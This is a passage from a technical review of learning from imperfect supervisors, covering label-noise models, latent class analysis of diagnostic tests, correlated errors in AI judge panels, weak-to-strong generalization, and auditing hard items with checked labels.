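Item response models, which come from educational testing, are less restrictive. In the simplest one, the log-odds of a correct answer are the annotator's ability minus the item's difficulty, so annotators usually get a hard enough item wrong. An exam marker knows the right answer, but when it is unknown, a 60% acceptance rate could mean that the claim is true and the log-odds are 0.41, or that it is false and they are −0.41. If the learner assumes that difficulty follows a bell curve centred on fairly easy items, it will prefer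 the first explanation, but because of that assumption rather than the votes.

Comparing reviewers of different ability can provide evidence about the true label. Suppose the reviewers with the best records on other claims accept a certain kind of claim 50% of the time, while weaker reviewers accept it 70% of the time. In an item response model, higher ability always makes the correct answer more likely, so these claims are probably false even though most reviewers accept them. This inference depends on ability carrying over from easy claims to hard ones. A reviewer may have a good record on easy claims because of knowledge that is useless, or even misleading, on hard ones.

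#### Treating hard items as outliers

*Noisy Label Learning with Instance-Dependent Outliers* (Nguyen, Ibrahim and Fu, 2024) uses one matrix per judge for most items and treats the remaining items as outliers. It shows that the outliers can't be identified from one judge's labels, because a flexible enough classifier can fit those labels perfectly if the judge is modelled as always right.

With several judges, the learner can compare their label rates. If each judge has a single matrix and there are two classes, the judges' acceptance rates for any kind of item must lie on the straight line between their rates for certainly true and certainly false items. Any item off the line is an outlier. Nguyen, Ibrahim and Fu prove that their method finds all the outliers and recovers the classifier, up to renaming the classes, if the outliers are a minority and lie off the line. One version of the proof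 also requires, for each class, a near-anchor point and a judge who almost always recognises that class. Another version replaces both requirements with the "sufficiently scattered" condition that Li and colleagues used.

In the claims example, three similar reviewers accept the easy true claims at rates of (98%, 98%, 98%) and the easy false ones at (2%, 2%, 2%). They accept one hard kind at (60%, 60%, 60%), which is on the line between those two points. The method would treat these hard claims as ordinary ones of which 60.4% are true, and return Reading C. It fits each reviewer's labels separately, so it doesn't use the reviewers' agreement on individual claims, which would have ruled out Reading C.

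If the rates were (60%, 90%, 30%), the method would detect the problem. It can therefore find items that are hard for some judges, but it misses items that are equally hard for all of them. When it finds an outlier, it labels that item using what the classifier has learned from the other items.

#### A different matrix for every item

*Label Correction of Crowdsourced Noisy Annotations with an Instance-Dependent Noise Transition Model* (Guo, Wang and Yi, 2023) lets each annotator's matrix vary with the item. A neural network predicts the matrix from the item's features. Guo, Wang and Yi train it on anchor points and prove that its predictions approach the true matrices as the number of anchor points grows. With near-anchor points, which belong to their class with probability at least 1 − *δ*, the guarantee weakens by an amount proportional to *δ*.

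When nobody supplies the anchor points, the learner again finds only the easiest ones, so the network must extrapolate to hard items. Guo, Wang and Yi choose between two classes by multiplying the probabilities of all the annotators' labels under each class. If the network applied the 2% error rate to hard claims, two acceptances and one rejection would give odds of 49 to 1 that the claim is true. The correct odds are 1.5 to 1 under Reading A and 1 to 1.5 under Reading B.

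### Medical tests without a gold standard

Medical researchers have a similar problem when they estimate the accuracy of several tests without a gold standard, meaning a test that reliably gives the true diagnosis. They use latent class models, in which the disease is the hidden class and the tests are the judges. *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (Pepe and Janes, 2007) derives the accuracy formulas for three tests and finds that the formulas "clearly have no basis" if the tests don't err independently. Difficulty is one cause of dependence here too. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* points out that all the tests may be better at detecting severe cases than mild ones.

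Spencer (2008), in *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?*, collects cases in which the truth was available. In one, 666 people took three hearing tests. In another, researchers asked 954 university graduates in three different ways whether they had ever received a failing or very low grade, then compared the answers with the university's records.

| | Error rate in the model | Actual error rate |
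|---|---|---|
| First hearing test, people without impairment | 12.9% | 40.1% |
| First hearing test, people with impairment | 15.9% | 33.6% |
| First survey question, graduates with a low grade | 2.1% | 26.2% |

The independence assumption can fail badly in the survey. Someone who has forgotten a bad grade, or wants to hide it, is likely to give the same wrong answer however the question is worded. The three answers then agree, so the model treats them as correct.

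Spencer explains the direction of the error with a theorem from 1988. The model constructs its two hidden classes to account for the agreement between the tests, and these classes may differ from the true ones. If the tests carry no information about the truth beyond what the hidden class provides, and the estimated error rates add up to at most one, the real error rates are at least as high as the estimates. Spencer extends this to some models in which cases differ in difficulty.

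Human verdicts raise the same difficulty. One study that Spencer discusses used 411 American trials for burglary and car theft, in which researchers had recorded both the jury's verdict and the judge's opinion. Two verdicts per trial are too few to estimate the error rates, so the study assumed that judges and juries had the same error rates for both crimes but that the share of guilty defendants differed. That gives six observed numbers for six unknowns. The resulting estimates were that juries acquitted 19% of guilty defendants and convicted 0.9% of innocent ones. Spencer doubts that the error rates were constant, since cases differ in difficulty and in the strength of the evidence.

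Statisticians have tried to solve this by modelling the dependence. Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, show that assuming the wrong kind of dependence biases the estimates, and that with few tests the data may not show which kind is right. Their model assumes that some patients always get correct results and that the tests err independently on the rest. This is close to the claims example, but with an error rate of zero instead of 2% on easy claims. A rival model draws each patient's severity from a bell curve, and that severity makes all the tests more or less likely to be positive.

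In *Estimating Diagnostic Error without a Gold Standard*, Erosheva and Joutard fit both models to results from six chlamydia tests on 4,583 women. The two models fit about equally well, with misfit scores of 48.7 for Albert and Dodd's model and 48.6 for the bell-curve model (lower is better). Yet one test detected an estimated 86% of infections under the first model and 75% under the second. A second measure of fit favoured the bell curve, but Erosheva and Joutard's simulations showed that such measures don't always favour the model that generated the data. The model with independent errors had a misfit score of 605, so the data showed that the tests' errors were dependent, but not clearly in what way.

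More tests would help, but perhaps not enough. According to *Latent Class Analysis*, a study of tests for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, the two forms of dependence are usually very hard to tell apart with ten or fewer tests. Albert and Dodd recommend reporting the range of estimates from different models. According to a National Institutes of Health summary, they later found that having true diagnoses for even a small share of patients made the choice of model much less important.

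A second or third test is still useful despite these problems. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* found in simulations that wrongly assuming independence is much better than treating a single imperfect test as the truth.

### Whether AI judges share errors

Language models are cheap enough to use in large panels. Researchers often summarise how much such a panel is worth by its effective size,

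*J* / (1 + (*J* − 1) · *ρ*)

where *J* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. This is the number of independent judges whose average error would vary by the same amount.

Differences in difficulty between items can make the effective size small on their own, so a small effective size doesn't prove that the judges have the same blind spots. Under Reading A, the reviewers' errors have a correlation of 0.27 across all the claims, which gives ten reviewers an effective size of 2.9. They still judge each claim independently, and a large enough panel would get every claim right. A useful study therefore has to separate difficulty from other causes of correlated errors.

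*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine models from seven developers label how the sentences in each pair were related, and took the most common answer among 100 people as the true label. On the main dataset of 1,000 pairs, the panel's effective size was 2.2 independent judges. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas the expected number would have been less than one if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time.

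To account for difficulty, Kohli divided the pairs into three groups by how much people disagreed about them, then simulated models that erred independently within each group. The simulated panel was right about 94% of the time, compared with 72% for the real one. This measure of difficulty explained only 7% of the shortfall from full independence, or 13.5% with ten groups.

However, a pair that people find easy may be hard for every model, and this measure would miss it. The models also had a common bias toward answering "contradiction", which accounted for half of the mistakes that all nine shared.

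Better ways of combining the votes hardly helped. Dawid and Skene's method and accuracy-weighted voting closed at most 11% of the gap, even when Kohli let them use the correct answers. The panel never beat its best member by more than 0.2 percentage points on the three sentence datasets, and on one it was 6.5 points worse.

More accurate models don't necessarily make more independent mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two answers. Ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each, had an error correlation of 0.21, making them equivalent to 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were 91% to 93% accurate on one benchmark, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

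Adjusting for difficulty barely changed the correlations between frontier models, but Hossain and colleagues measured difficulty by how well the small models did. Different items may be hard for frontier models, since the average correlation between a frontier model and a small one was only 0.07.

Wrong reference answers could also explain much of the result. Suppose that 4% of the reference answers are wrong, and that the judges err independently on another 4% of questions. Each judge would appear to be about 92% accurate, and their apparent errors would have a correlation of 0.48, because they would all be marked wrong wherever the reference answer was wrong. Hossain and colleagues found that adding random mistakes to the reference labels hardly changed the correlation for the ten weaker judges. That is less reassuring for frontier models, which make so few mistakes of their own that wrong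 reference answers would account for a much larger share of their apparent errors.

Mixing strong and weak judges made the errors less correlated but didn't always improve the verdicts. Adding five small models to six frontier models doubled the panel's effective size, from 1.9 to 3.8. The mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier models from different companies. On a second benchmark, where the frontier models were less accurate, the mixed panel did better, at 71.3% against 68.0%.

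A low correlation can also be misleading. Hossain and colleagues show that when mistakes are concentrated in a subgroup of judges, the average correlation can fall while the majority verdict gets less reliable.

### Asking judges what others will say

In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) ask judges to predict how others will vote, instead of collecting more votes, and choose the answer that gets more votes than predicted. In their best-known example, most people say that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and expect others to agree. People who know that the capital is Harrisburg also expect most others to say Philadelphia. The correct answer therefore gets more votes than predicted, even though it loses the vote.

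Votes can't guarantee the truth, even if the judges also report their confidence. In the example below, each panel knows the rates in the first three rows and reasons correctly from them, but doesn't know whether the claim it is judging is true.

| | Lenient panel | Strict panel |
|---|---|---|
| Claims of this kind that are true | 50% | 33.3% |
| True claims that a judge accepts | 90% | 60% |
| False claims that a judge accepts | 60% | 20% |
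| The claim in question | false | true |
| Judges who accept it | 60% | 60% |
| Confidence of those who accept | 60% | 60% |
| Confidence of those who reject | 80% | 80% |
| Average prediction of the share who accept | 73% | 38% |

The votes and confidence levels are identical for the two claims, so any rule that uses only these must be wrong about one of them. The claims can be told apart by how each panel predicted the vote. The lenient panel expected 73% to accept and only 60% did, so "reject" is surprisingly popular. The strict panel expected 38% to accept and 60% did, so "accept" is surprisingly popular.

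The method works because a judge who is unsure about a claim predicts that the share of judges accepting it will fall between the acceptance rates for true and false claims. If true claims are accepted more often than false ones, a true claim will get more acceptances than the average prediction and a false claim will get fewer. The method can therefore correct for lenience without knowing the error rates, and it needs only one question.

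MIT reports that across questions on state capitals, general knowledge, skin diagnoses and art prices, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting and 22% to 24% fewer than two methods based on confidence. These are relative reductions, so most of the errors remained.

The judges must also have a realistic idea of how they and others err. Under Reading B, 60% of reviewers accept a claim that is false. Suppose the reviewers believe that 60% of them accept such a claim when it is true and 40% when it is false, and that true and false claims are equally common. They would predict an acceptance rate of about 50% on average. At the actual rate of 60%, "accept" would be surprisingly popular, and the method would wrongly select it.

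## Training on the labels most likely to be right

If adding reviewers doesn't settle the hard claims, a learner can leave them out and train only on the labels most likely to be right. The trained model, usually called the student, must then generalize to the claims that were left out.

In the claims example, this means keeping the labels on the 800 easy claims and discarding those on the 200 hard ones. All three assumptions hold for the remaining claims, so the methods from earlier sections recover the correct error rates and labels.

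But Readings A, B and C agree about the easy claims and differ only about the hard ones. Keeping only the easy labels leaves the learner with even less information, because it discards the evidence that the reviewer accepts one kind of hard claim 60% of the time. It also requires a new assumption that what the student learns from easy claims gives the right answers on hard ones. The remaining labels can't test this assumption, because a student that is right about every hard claim can fit them just as well as one that is wrong about every hard claim.

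The learner also has to know which labels to discard. Here it can identify the hard claims because the reviewer's decisions on them are split. This would not work for the faulty tax answers, because the program that wrote them makes the same mistake every time.

### From easy items to hard ones

Burns and colleagues, who introduced weak-to-strong training, also tested whether models trained on easy items with true labels generalize to hard ones. Because the labels were true, any failure on hard items had to come from the choice of training items.

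The chess puzzles had difficulty ratings based on how often people solve them. Models trained on puzzles rated below cutoffs of 800 to 1300 often improved on puzzles rated up to 1500 or higher. On puzzles rated 2000 or more, they did no better than the same models without this training, and sometimes slightly worse.

The results for language tasks were better. Burns and colleagues defined an item's difficulty by the size of the smallest model that reliably got it right. With the number of items fixed and every label correct, including harder items in the training set generally raised accuracy. Still, large models trained only on easy items often did well. The test sets contained items of all difficulties, so these results are weaker evidence about hard items than the chess result.

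When the student trains on the supervisor's own labels, the kind of mistakes also matters. In one experiment, the student could copy the supervisor exactly because the supervisor used some of the same features, and it barely improved on the supervisor's accuracy. When Burns and colleagues replaced the supervisor's mistakes with the same number of random ones, the student became much more accurate than its labels. In a more extreme test, they wrote the supervisor's answer into each question, and the student recovered about 0.2% of the accuracy gap, compared with about 20% in the original tasks.

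They caution that people supervising superhuman models may make different kinds of errors from the small models in their experiments. One check they suggest is to have third graders supervise a strong model and see whether the results are similar.

### How a student can repair its teacher's mistakes

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, explain when a student can do better than its supervisor, which they call the teacher. Their teacher labels some items and abstains on others. It always gives the same item the same label, so its error rate on any item it labels is either 0 or 100%. For this reason, they argue that the usual models of label noise, including instance-dependent noise, don't suit this setting.

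Pseudolabel correction means that the student is more accurate than the labels it trained on. Coverage expansion means that it is also accurate on items the teacher left unlabelled.

Both effects depend on neighbours, such as different wordings of the same film review. A student is robust on a review if it gives the review and its neighbours the same label. Suppose the teacher mislabels one review but correctly labels most of its paraphrases. A robust student that copied this mistake would mislabel the paraphrases too, so it would disagree with more of the teacher's labels than if it labelled every version correctly.

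This works only if the student can't easily reproduce the teacher's rule. Suppose the teacher labels a review positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible". A student that only counts words can copy this rule exactly, mistakes included, and learn nothing about other reviews. A student that uses a language model's representation of the whole text can't copy the rule as easily and can learn what positive reviews have in common.

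The neighbourhood condition is called expansion. Within one class, let *B* be the items the teacher labels correctly and *A* the items it labels wrongly. The condition requires that

P(neighbours of *U* | *A*) > *c* · P(*U* | *B*)

for every large enough part *U* of *B* that consists of the items some possible student gets right and is robust on. In other words, a large share of the correctly labelled items must have a large share of the wrongly labelled ones as neighbours. The closer *c* is to 1, the better connected the two groups are.

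Let *α* be the teacher's error rate in the class, which must be below one half. If the student is robust on every item and doesn't disagree with the teacher too often, its true error rate is at most

(share of the teacher's labels it disagrees with) + *α* · (1 − 3*c*/2)

A student that disagrees with the teacher's labels exactly where they are wrong disagrees with a share *α* of them, where *α* is the teacher's error rate. With *c* close to 1, the bound is then about *α*/2. The bound is higher for students that are not robust everywhere.

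Lang and colleagues tested this on film reviews, using the two-word rule as the teacher. Among the negative reviews that the rule covered, the rule mislabeled about 11% and the student about 4%, with a measured expansion of 0.85. Among the positive ones, the rule mislabeled about 33% and the student about 35%, with an expansion of 0.50. The student's figures are the worst of five training runs. The student improved on the rule only for negative reviews, as the bounds had suggested.

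Lang and colleagues needed the true labels to measure expansion, because the condition depends on which of the teacher's labels are wrong. The part of the data with the worst expansion is also too hard to compute exactly, so they searched for it by repeatedly training students on different samples.

### When the mistakes cluster on hard items

Suppose that in the claims example, each claim's neighbours are all the other claims of its kind. A robust student then gives the same answer to all claims of the same kind.

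Under Reading B, 500 claims are false. The reviewer wrongly accepts 8 of the 400 easy ones and 60 of the 100 hard ones, so *α* is 13.6%, well below one half. The robust student that fits the labels best rejects the easy kind and accepts the hard kind. It is right about the 392 easy claims that the reviewer also got right, which are 91% of the correctly labelled false claims. But these have only 8 of the 68 wrongly labelled false claims as neighbours, or 12%. Expansion is therefore at most 0.13, and the bound is

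9.6% + 13.6% × (1 − 1.5 × 0.13) ≈ 20.6%

The student's actual error rate on false claims is 20%, because it is wrong about all 100 hard ones. The reviewer's was 13.6%, so the student's labels are worse than the reviewer's. If the same 68 mistakes had been spread evenly over all 500 false claims, expansion could have been close to 1. The student would have corrected every mistake, and the bound would have been about 6.8%.

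Expansion is also low under Reading A, at 0.19, and the bound is 16.4%. The student corrects every mistake, but the theorem can't guarantee this. When the reviewer's mistakes cluster on hard items that have no easy neighbours, the theorem is of little use, whether or not the student corrects them.

Discarding the labels on hard claims removes the misleading ones, but the student then needs neighbours that connect hard claims to easy ones. For items the teacher left unlabelled, a second theorem by Lang and colleagues requires expansion to both the correctly and the wrongly labelled items of the same class. For a fully robust student that fits the labels well, the error rate on unlabelled items is at most

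(*disagreement* − *cα*) / (*c* · (1 − 2*α*))

or *q*, whichever is larger, where *q* is the size below which a set of items doesn't have to meet the expansion condition. With *α* at 2%, a student that overrules only the reviewer's mistakes on easy claims, an expansion of 0.5 and a *q* of 2%, this comes to about 2%. The student would then be right about nearly all the hard claims without having seen a label for any of them.

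However, if hard claims have only each other as neighbours, *c* is zero and the student can give any answer. A hard claim's neighbours must also share its true class. A false claim may fool the reviewer because it resembles true ones, and if its easy neighbours are true claims, a robust student will accept it too, even if the reviewer's label is discarded.

In the film experiment, the connections were good enough to be useful. The student misclassified 16% of the negative reviews and 29% of the positive reviews that the two-word rule left unlabelled.

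### Items with both easy and hard features

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) traces this kind of connection to items that contain both an easy and a hard pattern. A program might have both an obvious crash and a subtle bug. The reviewer rejects it because of the crash, and the student can learn from the label that the subtle bug is also a reason for rejection. The student may then reject programs that have only the subtle bug.

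*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) proves that this can happen when one small neural network trains another. Its artificial items contain easy signals, hard signals or both, along with random noise. The weak network is right only half the time on items with hard signals alone, however it is trained. The strong network is able to classify every item correctly, and it can learn to do so almost perfectly from the weak network's labels. Among other conditions, items with both signals must outnumber items with only hard signals by a large enough factor.

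This condition could be hard to meet in oversight. If developers train a model on human approval until its obvious flaws disappear, few of its programs will contain both an obvious crash and a subtle bug.

The weak network's labels on hard-only items are also less harmful than a human supervisor's might be. Half of them are right, so they don't push the student towards either answer. A supervisor who is usually wrong about such items would push the student towards the wrong answer, so discarding that supervisor's labels would help more.

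With plenty of data, the strong network does best early in training, while it still disagrees with some of the wrong labels. In experiments by Oh and colleagues, training it until it matched every label removed nearly all the benefit. The best time to stop is hard to find without true labels. On language tasks, Burns and colleagues recovered 10 percentage points more of the accuracy gap when they used true labels, rather than the supervisor's, to decide when to stop.

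### Letting the strong model correct the labels

A learner can use the strong model to replace doubtful labels instead of discarding them. In label refinement, the strong model is given some examples labelled by the weak model and then generates new labels, which become the training data. Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, prove that an error can remain with this method however much data there is.

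They treat the strong model as a mixture of several ways of answering, called concepts. The target task needs the same concepts but in different proportions, and the strong model has to infer the proportions from the weak labels. Let *r*(*k*) be the right share of concept *k* for some question. The share that the model uses is

*r̂*(*k*) = Σⱼ *M*(*j*, *k*) · *r*(*j*)

where *M*(*j*, *k*) is the probability that the model infers concept *k* when *j* is right. This has the same form as the equation that links true labels to the supervisor's labels, except that the table of mistakes now describes the strong model's inferences.

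Suppose the task always needs one concept, but the model infers another 10% of the time. About 10% of the new labels then come from the wrong concept, and refining more questions doesn't lower that share. Somerstep and colleagues show that training directly on the weak labels also leaves an error in their setting. They describe a procedure that removes this error by undoing the mixing (deconvolution), but say it is idealised and may not be practical. Their proofs assume the strong model is a mixture of concepts, so the proofs don't rule out better results from refinement in other settings.

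### Confidence and agreement as guides

The simplest way to choose labels is to keep the ones the supervisor is most confident about. Burns and colleagues kept only the most confident 5% to 20% of a weak model's labels in each class. This helped when about 60% of the weak model's labels were correct, but not when 70% to 80% were. The weak model's confidence generally matched its accuracy, so poor calibration doesn't explain the result.

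People's confidence may be a worse guide. Psychologists have long reported a hard–easy effect, in which people are overconfident on hard questions and less overconfident, or even underconfident, on easy ones. They disagree about how much of the effect comes from the way researchers choose questions and analyse the answers. The judges of mathematical proofs described earlier may also have been overconfident, since they seem not to have flagged most of their mistakes.

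Selection can still work when the reviewer is overconfident, because the learner only needs to rank the labels by how likely they are to be right. Suppose the reviewer reports 98% confidence on easy claims and 80% on hard ones, but is right about only 60% of the hard ones. Keeping only labels with at least 90% confidence still removes all the hard claims.

The problem is hard claims that feel easy. Suppose instead that the reviewer is sure about all the easy claims and 30% of the hard ones, but is no more accurate on that 30% than on the other hard ones. The learner keeps 860 labels. Under Reading A, 40 of them (4.7%) are wrong, so the dataset looks clean. But 24 of the 60 hard labels are wrong, the same 40% as before. Under Reading B, 36 of the 60 are wrong, so the remaining hard labels still point the student to the wrong answer.

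Agreement between judges has a similar weakness. In *DC-W2S*, Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues (2026) had several automatic judges check the steps of an AI model's reasoning about genes. They gave each step one score for how much the judges agreed about it and another for how much they agreed about similar steps. They balanced the training set across the four combinations of high and low scores rather than keeping only the highest-scoring steps, because they found that training mainly on trivial agreement limited how well the student model learned.

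Their error bound builds on the one by Lang and colleagues and assumes that a step's reliability score equals the probability that its label is correct. This assumption fails if the judges make the same mistake on a whole group of similar hard steps, because both scores are then high even though the labels are wrong.

### Learning which labels to trust

Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, train a small neural network to predict which of the teacher's labels are correct. Its input is the teacher's last-layer activations when the teacher finishes its answer, not the text of the question or answer. The network is trained on questions with known answers, then scores the teacher's labels on different questions, for which it needs no true labels. The student trains on the highest-scoring labels.

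In the table below, the unfiltered labels are a random selection of the same size as the filtered set, although the selection for AIME took difficulty into account. The last column shows the result of training on the same number of true labels.

| Teacher and student | Test | Teacher | Student before training | Unfiltered labels | Filtered labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2 1B and 7B | five multiple-choice tests | 43.1% | 65.1% | 69.3% | 73.7% | 73.8% |
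| Qwen3 1.7B and 8B | AIME (competition mathematics) | 4.3% | 18.9% | 26.0% | 26.6% | 27.4% |
| Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.1 8B | MATH (competition mathematics) | 43.5% | 45.8% | 43.0% | 51.1% | 51.7% |
| OLMo2 1B and 7B | chess puzzles | 28.5% | 0% | 37.0% | 41.2% | 52.9% |

In the first experiment, the filter closed nearly all the remaining gap to true labels. Choosing labels by the teacher's confidence gave 69.2%, no better than random selection, although showing the teacher five worked examples first raised this to 72.0%. In the MATH experiment, training on the teacher's most confident labels left the student less accurate than before training, at 41.3%. Choosing by confidence did work better than the filter for one of the eight students trained on chess puzzles.

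The multiple-choice result probably overstates how well the filter works on new questions. The network was trained on about 100,000 questions in the training set of MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Many of these came from other tests, including ARC and OpenBookQA, which account for three of the five tests here. The network had therefore probably been trained on the true answers to many of the questions it was filtering. It separated correct from wrong labels almost perfectly on those three tests, but much less well on the other two, SciQ and SocialIQA. Uzunoğlu and colleagues attribute its strong average performance mainly to the size of MMLU.

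About 90% of the filter's advantage over random selection also comes from those three tests. On SciQ and SocialIQA, the 7B student gained only 0.8 and 1.5 percentage points from filtering.

#### What the filter does with hard items

In the AIME experiment, a teacher that scored 4.3% on the AIME test supervised a much better student, but about 69% of the labels used for training were correct. The labels were the teacher's answers to problems from Omni-MATH, a separate collection that includes many easier problems. The filter kept 416 of these answers, and 83% of those were to problems in the two easiest groups, which make up only a quarter of the collection.

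The two hardest groups make up two thirds of the collection, but only 51 of the 416 answers the filter kept came from them, and only about 10 of those 51 were correct. The student still improved on AIME, which is some evidence that learning carries over from easier problems to harder ones. But training on unfiltered labels produced most of that improvement, and filtering added only 0.6 percentage points.

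Qwen models are also known to improve at mathematics when trained with meaningless rewards, so their gains may not come from the labels. Uzunoğlu and colleagues therefore ran the MATH experiment with a Llama student, because researchers have found Llama models much less prone to such gains. The Llama result is more convincing, because training on unfiltered labels made the student worse and training on filtered labels made it much better.

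In chess, the filter also tended to select easy puzzles, but this doesn't explain all of its benefit. A 14B Qwen student reached 44.1% with filtered labels, 38.1% with randomly chosen ones, and only 35.9% with randomly chosen labels on puzzles as easy as the filtered ones. Correct labels therefore mattered more for that student than easy puzzles.

#### Where the extra information comes from

The trust function avoids the problem of identifying the true labels by using information that the supervisor's labels don't contain. Checked labels on the first set of questions show which internal states go with correct answers, and the method relies on the same relationship holding on the new questions. This assumption differs from anchor points and irreducibility, and it can fail. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained the network on chess puzzles and applied it to multiple-choice questions, it scored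 a correct label above a wrong one only 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A network trained on MMLU did so 92% of the time.

A change from easy to hard questions might cause a similar failure even if the format stayed the same. If the checked labels cover only questions that people can answer reliably, the network never learns what the teacher's internal state looks like when the teacher gets harder questions wrong. A learner also can't read a human supervisor's internal state, so the method would need some other sign of when a person is right.

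Uzunoğlu and colleagues also describe how to decide how many labels to keep, using a small checked sample of the new items. For each possible cutoff, they calculate an upper limit on the share of wrong labels,

*r* + √(ln(1/*δ*) / (2*n*))

where *r* is the share of wrong labels among the *n* checked items above the cutoff, and *δ* is the accepted risk that the limit is too low. They then keep as many labels as they can without the limit exceeding a target. With 3,000 checked chess puzzles and a target of 10%, this kept 16.1% of the labels. The formula is valid for a cutoff chosen in advance. After a correction for trying 3,000 cutoffs, none of them met the target, although the real share of wrong labels did stay below 10%.

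Even a valid limit on the error rate applies only to the average over all the labels kept. If hard items supplied 10% of those labels, every label on a hard item could be wrong without the average error rate exceeding the target.

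## Checking hard items against the truth and helping the supervisor judge them

A low average error rate can hide mistakes on hard items, so someone has to find the true labels for some of those items. These labels can come from an expert, a formal proof, a test or a later outcome. The alternative is to help the supervisor make fewer mistakes on hard items.

### Ten checks in the claims example

Suppose an auditor draws ten claims at random from the kind that the reviewer accepts 60% of the time, and establishes for certain whether each one is true. Under Reading A all ten are true, and under Reading B all ten are false. Under Reading C, where about 60% of these claims are true, the results are nearly always mixed. The chance that all ten are true is

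0.604¹⁰ ≈ 0.0065

or about 0.65%. Extra labels from the reviewer could never separate Readings A and B, so checked labels are a way round the limit that Zhu and colleagues proved for hard items.

The checks also make anchor points on hard claims usable. If all ten claims of a kind turn out to be false, that kind is probably an anchor point for "false", and the reviewer's 60% acceptance rate is the error rate for it. The learner can then use that rate instead of the 2% rate from the easiest claims.

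Ten true claims don't prove that the whole kind is true. If 26% of the kind were false, ten random checks would still all come out true about 5% of the time. Ten checks are enough for a best guess, but a decision that requires more than 90% certainty needs about 29, all with the same result. These checks don't cover the claims accepted 40% of the time, which need checks of their own.

### Which claims to check

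The simplest audit draws claims at random from the whole batch. Only one claim in ten is of the 60% kind, so finding ten of them takes about 100 checks on average, and about 150 checks give a 95% chance of finding at least ten. An auditor who samples only the hard claims can check ten of each hard kind with 20 checks.

A random audit is even less informative if the auditor reports only the overall error rate. The reviewer is wrong about 9.6% of all claims under Reading A and 13.6% under Reading B. With 100 checks, the standard error is about 3 percentage points, which is too large to distinguish the two readings reliably. Checking a single claim of a hard kind would distinguish them.

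Checks are even more useful if the auditor takes the reviewer's decisions into account. Among claims of the 60% kind, the three readings predict the following.

| | Accepted claims that are true | Rejected claims that are true |
|---|---|---|
| Reading A | 100% | 100% |
| Reading B | 0% | 0% |
| Reading C | 98.7% | 3.0% |

If these are the only possibilities, checking one accepted claim and one rejected claim is nearly enough to tell which reading is correct. Both claims are true under Reading A and false under Reading B. Under Reading C, the accepted claim is true and the rejected one false about 96% of the time.

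An auditor who looks only at accepted claims can't easily distinguish Readings A and C, because ten accepted claims would all be true 88% of the time under Reading C. Later outcomes are often available only for accepted items. A bank learns whether a borrower repays only if it makes the loan, and a software team learns whether a patch causes trouble only if it installs the patch. Such outcomes would expose Reading B, since every accepted claim of the 60% kind would turn out to be false, but they wouldn't show whether the reviewer was right to reject the others. Someone would have to act on a few rejected items, or check them another way, to find that out.

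Checking more hard claims than easy ones distorts the estimate of the reviewer's average error rate unless the auditor corrects for it. If the auditor checked equal numbers of all four kinds of claim, the error rate under Reading A would appear to be 21%. Weighting each kind by its share of the batch brings the estimate back to 9.6%.

Split decisions help the auditor recognise hard items, but not those on which the supervisor is consistently wrong, so the auditor also has to check some items that look easy.

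### Choosing between supervisors

Checked labels can also help a learner decide which of several supervisors to trust. Li and Cai study this for supervisors who give numerical scores and students that fit a linear model to them. In their two worlds with identical unlabelled data, each item has three features, *u*, *z* and *v*, which are independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. The two supervisors' scores are

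*g*₁ = 2*u* + *z* + *v* and *g*₂ = −2*u* + *z* − *v*

The true score is ½*u* + *v* in one world and −½*u* − *v* in the other. A student can use *u* and *z* but not *v*, so the first supervisor's student learns 2*u* + *z* and the second supervisor's student learns −2*u* + *z*. The students' mean squared errors are as follows.

| Student trained on | Error if the truth is ½*u* + *v* | Error if the truth is −½*u* − *v* |
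|---|---|---|
| First supervisor | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Second supervisor | 8.25 | 4.25 |
| Equal mixture of the two | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Best mixture for that world | 2 | 2 |

The best mixture gives the first supervisor a weight of 5/8 in one world and 3/8 in the other. Without checked labels, no method of choosing the weights can guarantee an expected error below 2.25 in both worlds. But the true scores in the two worlds have opposite signs on every item, so one accurate checked label would be enough to tell which world is real, just as one checked hard claim is enough to tell Reading A from Reading B.

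With more supervisors, the learner still needs only a little information about the truth. It already knows how the students' predictions differ from one another. What it lacks is how the truth lines up with those differences, and *m* supervisors can produce at most *m* − 1 independent ones. If the learner also knows exactly how the supervisors were trained, it can work out part of the answer from their scores. Li and Cai call the amount left over the unresolved trace, *d*. With *n* checked labels, the expected extra error from imperfect weights is at most

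*s*² · *d* / *n*

where *s*² is an upper limit on the mean squared difference between the checked labels and whatever the learner already predicts for them. They also prove that, in the worst case, no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

The formula doesn't include the size of the student's representation. Choosing weights for three supervisors leaves at most two unresolved directions, whether the student uses ten features or ten thousand. In Li and Cai's simulations, the extra error roughly doubled when *d* went from 2 to 4, and again from 4 to 8.

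The number of checks needed to tell whether a student will be better than the supervision it trains on depends on the size of the gain or loss, and on whether the supervisors raise the same question or different ones. In one simulation, when all the supervisors raised the same question, 100 to 110 checked labels were enough to get the answer right for every supervisor 90% of the time, whether there were two supervisors or 256. When the questions were unrelated, the number rose from 175 for two supervisors to 749 for 256.

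These results cover only squared error and a single linear learner shared by all the supervisors, such as a linear model on fixed features. They apply to fine-tuning a whole network only to the extent that a linear approximation describes it, and all the experiments use artificial data. The theorems don't cover a reviewer who accepts or rejects claims. Good weights also can't correct a mistake that every supervisor makes, because any mixture of their scores contains it.

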